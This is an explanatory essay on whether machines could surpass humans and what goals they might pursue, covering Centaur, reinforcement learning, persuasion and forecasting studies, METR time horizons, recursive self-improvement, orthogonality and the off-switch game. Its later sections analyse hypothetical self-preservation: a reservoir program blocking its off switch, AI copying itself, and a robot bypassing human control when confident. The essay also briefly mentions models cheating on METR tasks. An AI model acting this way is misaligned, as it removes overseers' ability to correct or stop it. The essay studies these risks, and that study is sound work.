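Some psychologists have gone back to simulating people on purpose, now starting with a language model. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues described 160 psychology experiments in plain text and collected more than 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in them. They then trained Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices, and called the result Centaur.

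On participants it had not trained on, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.56 for conventional models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. This means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, and the conventional models 57 per cent. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also still predicted choices well when an experiment was changed, for example when a new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Llama without the extra training had a loss of 0.58, nearly as good as the specialised models, so pretraining alone had already taught it a good deal about how people choose.

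Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, which Newell had also wanted. But Newell and Simon could read every step GPS took, whereas Centaur's steps are spread over billions of weights. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) called it a model without a theory. Centaur matches people's choices in the experiments it was trained on, but Bowers and colleagues found that in a memory test outside those experiments it could recall 256 digits. People manage about seven, so Centaur could not be remembering the digits as a person does.

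Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions it is given. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, they replaced the task description with an order to choose the letter J every time. A person would choose J, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices, and on some tasks it still did better than the conventional models. It had probably learned patterns in the sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. It did best with the proper instructions, though, so the instructions had some effect.

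Another problem is that Centaur predicts each choice after being given the person's previous ones. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it play through experiments by itself and found that its behaviour drifted away from people's, which matters to anyone hoping to replace human subjects with the model. Centaur may be more useful for finding gaps in existing theories. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that it predicted and a simple theory missed, and used them to improve the theory. The improved theory fitted the data about as well as Centaur did, and people could still understand it.

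### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning weakens the case that language models are simulations of people, because it scores them on outcomes instead of on their likeness to human text. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy attributed most of 2025's progress to longer reinforcement learning on models of similar size. Sutton's complaint that there is no right thing for a language model to say does not apply to this training, at least in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

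Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60 per cent. A user who asks once is now much more likely to get a solution. But the original model had a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so in a sense it could already solve it.

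In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good reasoning more frequent but had not created it, and had even narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

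In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence. They rewarded a Qwen model at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened habits the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so the result may reflect Qwen more than reinforcement learning in general.

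When a model gets hundreds of attempts at a problem, some of its successes may be lucky guesses. Answers in the American competition that many of these studies use are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another model. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on recent problems from that competition, even with many attempts.

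Longer training on more varied tasks may also give a model abilities it lacked before. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, and the training added little on some mathematics problems it had already mastered.

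These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the model has already learned. Charlie Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using artificial arithmetic problems so that they knew exactly what each model's pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for it. When the model could already solve the problems, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable, and it could not build on material that was entirely missing from pretraining.

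The distinction between adding and selecting is also partly a matter of degree. A program that plays random legal moves in Go would eventually produce a game as good as AlphaGo's, but nobody would say it plays as well as AlphaGo. An ability that appears once in a thousand attempts isn't much use unless someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A model that learns to do each familiar step reliably may also be able to complete a long chain of steps that no person has written down.

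## Does this conception show that machines will surpass humans?

If intelligence means making good decisions, the definition does not make human ability the upper limit. Machines already make better decisions than anyone in chess and Go, and the open question is whether they will do so across nearly all intellectual work. Someone may believe that machines could surpass people and still expect it to take a century, or to happen gradually even if machines help design their successors.

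### Why it is possible in principle

The idea that machines will surpass humans is older than the definition. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, thought that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they could think. They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to each other, so he expected them to take control at some stage. But he had in mind machines that would closely simulate the human mind, make mistakes and learn from a schoolmaster.

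The statistician I. J. Good also used humans as the model for machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought that designers would have to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could build an ultraintelligent machine, and that it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. So someone can model machine intelligence on humans and still expect machines to surpass them.

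The decision-quality conception offers a more direct argument:

1. Decision quality is a scale, and human performance is only one region of it.
2. A brain is a finite physical system. It has to fit inside a skull, it runs on about 20 watts, and its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second.
3. Machines do not share these limits. Their owners can add processors, run them faster and copy them.
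4. On many tasks, more computation leads to better decisions if the program uses it well, as search did in chess and training did in language.
5. Machines can therefore make better decisions than any person.

The argument is strong as a claim about what is possible. To reject it, one would have to hold that brains do something no machine can do, or that evolution happened to produce the best decision-maker that physics allows. But it does not apply to every task, since a careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly and no machine can do better. The fourth step also depends on a program that can use the extra computation, and the argument gives no reason to expect one by a particular date.

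Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described three forms that a machine's advantage might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do four years of thinking in about three and a half hours. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person but vastly smarter, as a person is smarter than a chimpanzee. Thinking faster doesn't help a mind that can't grasp the problem, so a chimpanzee that thought 10,000 times faster would presumably still not prove a theorem.

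Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a collective advantage of digital models in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). Identical models can learn from different data and pool the results by averaging the changes to their weights. For example, if one copy's text would raise a weight by 0.004 and another copy's text would lower it by 0.002, both copies raise it by the average, 0.001. They remain identical, and each has learned from text that only the other processed. People share knowledge by talking and teaching, which is far slower. In the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton estimates that digital copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

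Developers use a version of this mechanism whenever they train a large model on many chips at once. It lets a model learn more, but it also compensates for slow learning. Someone who read 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day would read about 4 billion words in sixty years. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on roughly 1 trillion words and still had less practical knowledge than a child in many areas. Chatbots also don't change their weights during ordinary use, so their copies pool nothing from conversations unless the developer later trains on those conversations.

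### What limits better decisions

Some outcomes are unpredictable however clever the forecaster is. Nobody can expect to call more than half of fair coin tosses correctly. In a system like the weather, small measurement errors also grow with time, and more computation cannot replace measurements that nobody has taken. If these errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

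Other problems are predictable but take too much work to solve, because the work grows exponentially, as it does in chess. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices. But finding a good approximation often takes much less computation. For a delivery company, a route that is nearly as short as the shortest one is good enough.

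Slow physical processes can also limit how much time a machine saves. If a drug takes ten years to develop and trials on patients account for six of them, a machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. It might save more time by choosing better drugs to test, so that fewer trials failed.

These limits apply to people too, and none of them is fixed at the human level. They affect how much greater intelligence would help. For example, a machine could be much more intelligent than any political analyst and still predict elections only slightly better.

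In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In their view, people are already close to the limit that unavoidable randomness sets on such tasks. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says these predictions are already false or soon will be.

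### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether AI can out-persuade trained people. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance.

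| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

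When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words almost at once. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI's advantage looks more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than his quality superintelligence, at least in this task.

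In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

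None of this quite tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Changing an opinion about a policy is not an action. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs the giver something, but many people want to help children, so they would hardly see it as against their interests. A closer test would compare how often an AI and a skilled fraudster could persuade people to hand over their savings, but no ethics committee would approve it. All the conversations also took place in writing between strangers, and human persuaders may do better face to face or with someone who trusts them.

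The prediction about self-interest therefore still stands, but the reason for it now looks weaker. If people were already nearly as persuasive as possible, an AI could not have shifted opinions over 50% more than world-champion debaters did.

### Forecasting

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

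Randomness limits even a perfect forecaster. Suppose a candidate in a close election has a 60 per cent chance of winning. A forecaster who knows this has an expected score of (0.6 × 0.4²) + (0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 of someone who knows nothing and guesses 50 per cent. Researchers would need a great many such elections to tell the two apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores language models and people on questions whose answers are not yet known. Lower scores are better. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, scored 0.081 after adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Forecasters would get roughly these scores if they always gave the true outcome a probability of 72 per cent and 68 per cent, respectively. The institute extended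 the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

At that point, the part of the prediction about forecasting was correct. But the result is a year old, and developers have released much stronger models since. ForecastBench also doesn't match the prediction closely, because it includes questions about share prices and economic statistics as well as politics, and it combines superforecasters' separate answers instead of having them work as a team with automated tools. Even a tie would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not win by a meaningful margin.

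### Does computer hardware tell us when?

One way to guess when machines will match people is to estimate how much computation the brain performs. Moravec, who argued in 1976 that computers were a million times too weak, did this in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

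Carlsmith (2020) made a more thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than 30 experts and using four methods. One method scales up from a better-understood part of the brain, as Moravec had done. Another counts the signals that cross the connections between brain cells, which number between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ each second. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives a 10,000-fold range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

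Moravec was roughly right about the hardware. Nvidia's H100, which AI companies have used since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. One chip is enough on Carlsmith's central estimate, and 100 are enough at the top of the range from counting signals. A million would reach 10²¹ operations a second.

But matching the brain's arithmetic did not produce a machine with the abilities of a person. Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is what a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform in about 19 years. The resulting model was useful for predicting text, but it did not match the abilities of a 19-year-old. The same chips run much better models today than they did in 2022, so software limited what they could do then. Memory matters too, since storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take about 1,250 of these chips.

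The decision-quality conception makes such estimates less relevant, because a machine that does not copy the brain may need far less computation than the brain, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, or far more, as Deep Blue did for chess. Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of how much computation would be enough for a program as efficient as the brain. It doesn't show when anyone will write that program, or how much computation a different program would need.

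### What time horizons measure

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures what models can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, however long the model takes.

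In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result can also depend on how METR counts runs in which a model cheats.

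Forecasts based on this trend depend on the growth rate. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. That would take about 20 months at the rate METR measured from 2024 onwards (one doubling every 89 days), but nearly four years at the average rate since 2019 (one doubling about every 196 days). Both forecasts assume that the trend continues into work that METR has not been able to test.

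A 50% chance of success is also too low for many jobs, especially those in which a series of tasks must all go right. And a long horizon shows that a model can often complete work that skilled people can complete, not that it does the work better. Results on quality are mixed. In the companies' own tests of AI research skills, summarised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), models generally outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging.

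Experts draw very different conclusions from this progress. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its demanding definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, and a system might automate AI research before it could do a judge's job. But a gap of some twenty years also suggests that the forecasters disagree about how far current methods will go.

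### Would it be rapid?

Good gave the classic argument for a rapid change. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century (the passage is reproduced on organism.earth). That forecast was wrong, but this does not refute the argument, which is about what would happen once the machine existed.

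The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because a machine may be able to design a better one without the improvements staying large or becoming quicker. His argument fits two very different cases. In one, the first redesign makes the machine 50 per cent better and each later one brings half the percentage gain of the one before. The machines improve forever but never become two and a half times as good as the original. In the other, every redesign brings a 50 per cent gain and takes half as long as the last, starting with a year. The improvement then has no limit, and all of it happens within two years.

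Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, disputed Good's conclusion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, so nobody can simply increase it. He also argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools, and that a brilliant person without them would achieve little. Finally, he pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he thought it still advances at a roughly steady pace, even with far more people working on it, because each new discovery is harder to make.

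The point about culture is less convincing now that language models are trained on a large part of human writing. The comparison with science is harder to dismiss. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites evidence from many industries that research effort has risen while the progress from each unit of effort has declined. But it also explains how progress can still speed up in calendar time if enough researchers work in parallel and share their results. AI could supply those researchers, so the dispute is about whether it would add them faster than the problems get harder.

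Cunningham and colleagues turned this question into a condition that researchers can try to measure. They define algorithmic efficiency so that if it triples, developers need only a third of the computation to train a model of the same ability. They then ask how much faster researchers find further improvements when efficiency is 1 per cent higher and staff and computation stay the same.

| Effect of 1 per cent more efficiency on the pace of discovery | Growth rate of efficiency after it has quadrupled |
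|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent faster | Half as high |
| 1 per cent faster | The same |
| 1.5 per cent faster | Twice as high |

The researchers call the last case a self-sustaining acceleration. To find out whether AI has reached it, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. They also estimate from past growth that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if 0.065 points add at least 1 per cent to research effort, or about 15 per cent per point.

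Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent per point. In a survey by Anthropic, the company's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The model in use by then scored about 16 points more than one from early 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any gain, and 9 per cent per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold rise in productivity. The researchers think the engineers very probably overstated the gain, so the true figure may be lower. They also think it has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

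The AI companies' other figures point in the same direction, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Mythos Preview made better decisions than its researchers in 64 per cent of the cases the company compared, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and the OpenAI figure measures how much the company uses its models, not what it gains from them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

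*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that assists researchers from AI that generates, tests and carries out successive improvements with little human direction. Nobody has yet demonstrated the second kind. A company could have AI write most of its code while people still choose the experiments and judge the results.

An acceleration could also run into a bottleneck. Suppose two stages of training each account for half of its cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only to 50.5 per cent, and further progress on that stage can't bring it below 50 per cent. Experiments are another possible bottleneck, since they took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. Even a thousand AI researchers working without rest would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

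Even a real acceleration might be limited to some fields. AI improves fastest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, and these skills also help it make training more efficient. The self-improvement loop could therefore speed up while progress in law, medicine or management remained slow. The acceleration could also spread to those fields, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from a few examples.

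In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computation, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and running models, and the share of their technical advances that AI produced. Outsiders could then replace the 9 per cent figure, which comes from a staff survey, with a measurement.

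## What does it imply about a machine's goals?

The definition of intelligence as decision quality does not specify an objective, so a machine could make better decisions than any person and still do something nobody wants.

Suppose a planning program runs a reservoir that feeds a hydroelectric dam. A storm is approaching, and the program estimates a 0.2 probability of heavy rain. If it keeps the reservoir full, the dam will generate 100 units of electricity, but heavy rain would flood 50 homes. If it releases water now, the dam will generate 70 units, and heavy rain would flood 5 homes.

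| Action | Expected electricity | Expected flooded homes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir full | 100 units | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Release water now | 70 units | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

A program that controls a dam keeps the reservoir full if its objective is to generate electricity. If its owners change the objective to protecting homes, it releases the water. If a saboteur then changes the objective to flooding as many homes as possible, it keeps the reservoir full again. The program's beliefs about the weather and the dam, and its method of choosing, stay the same throughout. Better knowledge of the river could make it more effective at either protecting homes or flooding them, depending on its objective.

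### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this observation into the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (a goal an agent pursues for its own sake). He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The thesis is hard to deny under that definition, because a procedure that searches for good plans can look for plans that serve any objective.

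The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to become less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a machine could plan brilliantly and still lack the faculty needed to understand them that way. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning how to get what he wants.

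The thesis is only about what is possible. It does not show which goals a particular machine is likely to have, or that it would be easy to give a machine the goal its designers intend. Bostrom made a separate guess that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. That guess depends on how people build the machine, and he made it before anyone had built a large language model.

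### Why many goals lead to similar behaviour

A harmless goal does not guarantee harmless behaviour, as the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expected sufficiently advanced systems to improve themselves, protect their objectives from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and thought they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

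The reservoir program shows how self-protection could arise. Suppose its objective is to generate as much electricity as possible over the next ten days, at 100 units a day. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that the staff will switch it off before it starts, which would leave the turbines idle. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected output is 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 units. If it can block the switch by giving up one day's output, its expected output is 900 units, so it blocks the switch even though nobody has programmed it to value its own survival. A program that protected homes would have a similar reason to block the switch if it predicted that more homes would flood while it was off.

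The calculation applies only if the program has information about the switch and can block it. If blocking it meant losing three days' output, the program's expected output would be only 700 units, and it would leave the switch alone. The objective must also cover the time after the shutdown, since a program scored only on today's output gains nothing by preventing a shutdown tonight.

The general claim, which Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, most people file a tax return to stay out of trouble, not because they have a drive to do so.

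Even a modest goal could lead an agent to gather resources without limit. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would keep checking only if using the extra resources didn't set back its goals and it had no better use for them. He adds that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent without cheap technology, or for one whose rivals already control the resources.

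Copying is another way for a system to protect itself. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a system would have reason to copy itself and spread the copies out, so that losing one matters less. An off switch on a single machine would then have limited use.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments don't show that every capable machine will try to seize power. Other parts of a machine's objective, such as a large penalty for disobeying the staff, may outweigh its reason to stop them from switching it off. But Bostrom warns against relying on a machine that cooperates only because doing so helps it reach its goal, since it would stop once it expected to do better another way.

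### The warning against expecting human motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) warned against imagining a machine that fears death or craves power, which is easy to do when discussing self-protection and resources. In the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008, he gave the example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with a completely different evolutionary history would have no reason to find women attractive. The artist probably treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without considering the alien's tastes.

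Yudkowsky's explanation is that people evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in their place. This works because all human brains have much the same machinery, but an AI need not share it. He cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people read stories about a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole earth. They tended to think of the computer in human terms, though less than other readers thought of God that way in otherwise identical stories.

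An alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin. The artist would make the same mistake in another form by replying that an intelligent alien would notice that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell and would change its tastes to match.

This warning means we can't assume that a very intelligent machine would be kind because wise people often are, or cruel because powerful people often are. *Giant cheesecake fallacy* quotes another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which someone argues that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument leaves out whether the machine would have any motive to make them. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence will kill everyone merely because it could makes the same mistake. The argument from instrumental goals is meant to supply the missing motive without relying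 on human psychology.

That motive requires neither consciousness nor malice. The reservoir program floods homes because its objective doesn't include them, whether or not it feels anything. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, similarly predicts that an AI would kill people as a side effect of pursuing its own ends, out of indifference rather than hatred.

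### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that planning ability can serve any goal, but they deny that this supports the usual argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
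2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

They argue that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. The claim about human control concerns general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain of interest. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, so such a machine should be able to as well. The claim that any intelligence can go with any goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow from the two premises.

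Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. A generally intelligent machine might reject a foolish goal. A purely instrumental one might never become dangerous. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any person, but it processes only the game. To threaten anyone, a much-improved AlphaGo would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of such thoughts could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

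The best reply comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021). In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he agrees that the machine could consider this thought, but points out that it would need a standard by which to judge its goal, and the standard it has is the goal itself. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers caring about ecosystems instead. It predicts a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it changes, so it keeps the goal.

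Häggström describes one case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees because this is the best way to get paperclips. It has used only instrumental intelligence to reflect on its goal and revise it.

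This answers the objection that the argument depends on two kinds of intelligence. The argument does not depend on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence either. A machine that was far better than people at engineering, persuasion and strategy, but no better at ethics, might not count as superintelligent, yet it could be just as hard to control. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

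But Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the machine has a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute. His reasoning would fail if there were an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would feel compelled to follow. He doubts that all of this is true. Even if it is, people might not be safe. If pleasure were the only good, for example, a moral machine might replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

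A trained machine may also have no single goal by which it judges all the others. People have many loosely held aims and revise some in light of others, and a neural network could be similar. If so, we can't tell from the definition of intelligence where the network's reflection would lead. But this uncertainty isn't enough for Müller and Cannon's argument, because reflection would remove the risk only if it reliably led to goals that are safe for people. They concede that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was the best outcome.

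### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell thinks the mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective at all. Müller and Cannon quote his description, in *Human Compatible* (2019), of the usual approach: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go". He compares the result to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found he could not eat. People cannot list everything they care about, so the reservoir's owners might ask for electricity and forget to mention the homes.

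Russell proposes a machine that aims to give people what they want but is uncertain what that is. It treats their behaviour, including any attempt to switch it off, as evidence of what they want. He and three colleagues tested the idea with a simple mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The robot in the model can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

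Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its action is worth +40 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth –60. Switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is (0.6 × 40) + (0.4 × –60) = 24 – 24 = 0.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, an informed human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is (0.6 × 40) + (0.4 × 0) = 24.

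The robot therefore leaves the switch working, even though it has no rule about switches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

But people sometimes make the wrong choice. The next table shows what happens if the human does so one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

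| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 24 | 19.2 |
| 0.95 | 35 | 38 | 33.9 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 36 |

At 60 per cent, the robot still does much better by waiting, but at 95 per cent it does slightly better by bypassing the human, because it expects the human to block more good actions than bad ones. This may be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But if the robot is overconfident at 95 per cent, people lose the off switch in a situation where they need it.

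Making the robot extremely uncertain does not solve the problem, because it then becomes worse at choosing which actions to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. Later work also emphasised uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also considers a robot that cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. The 95 per cent case shows that some uncertainty may not be enough.

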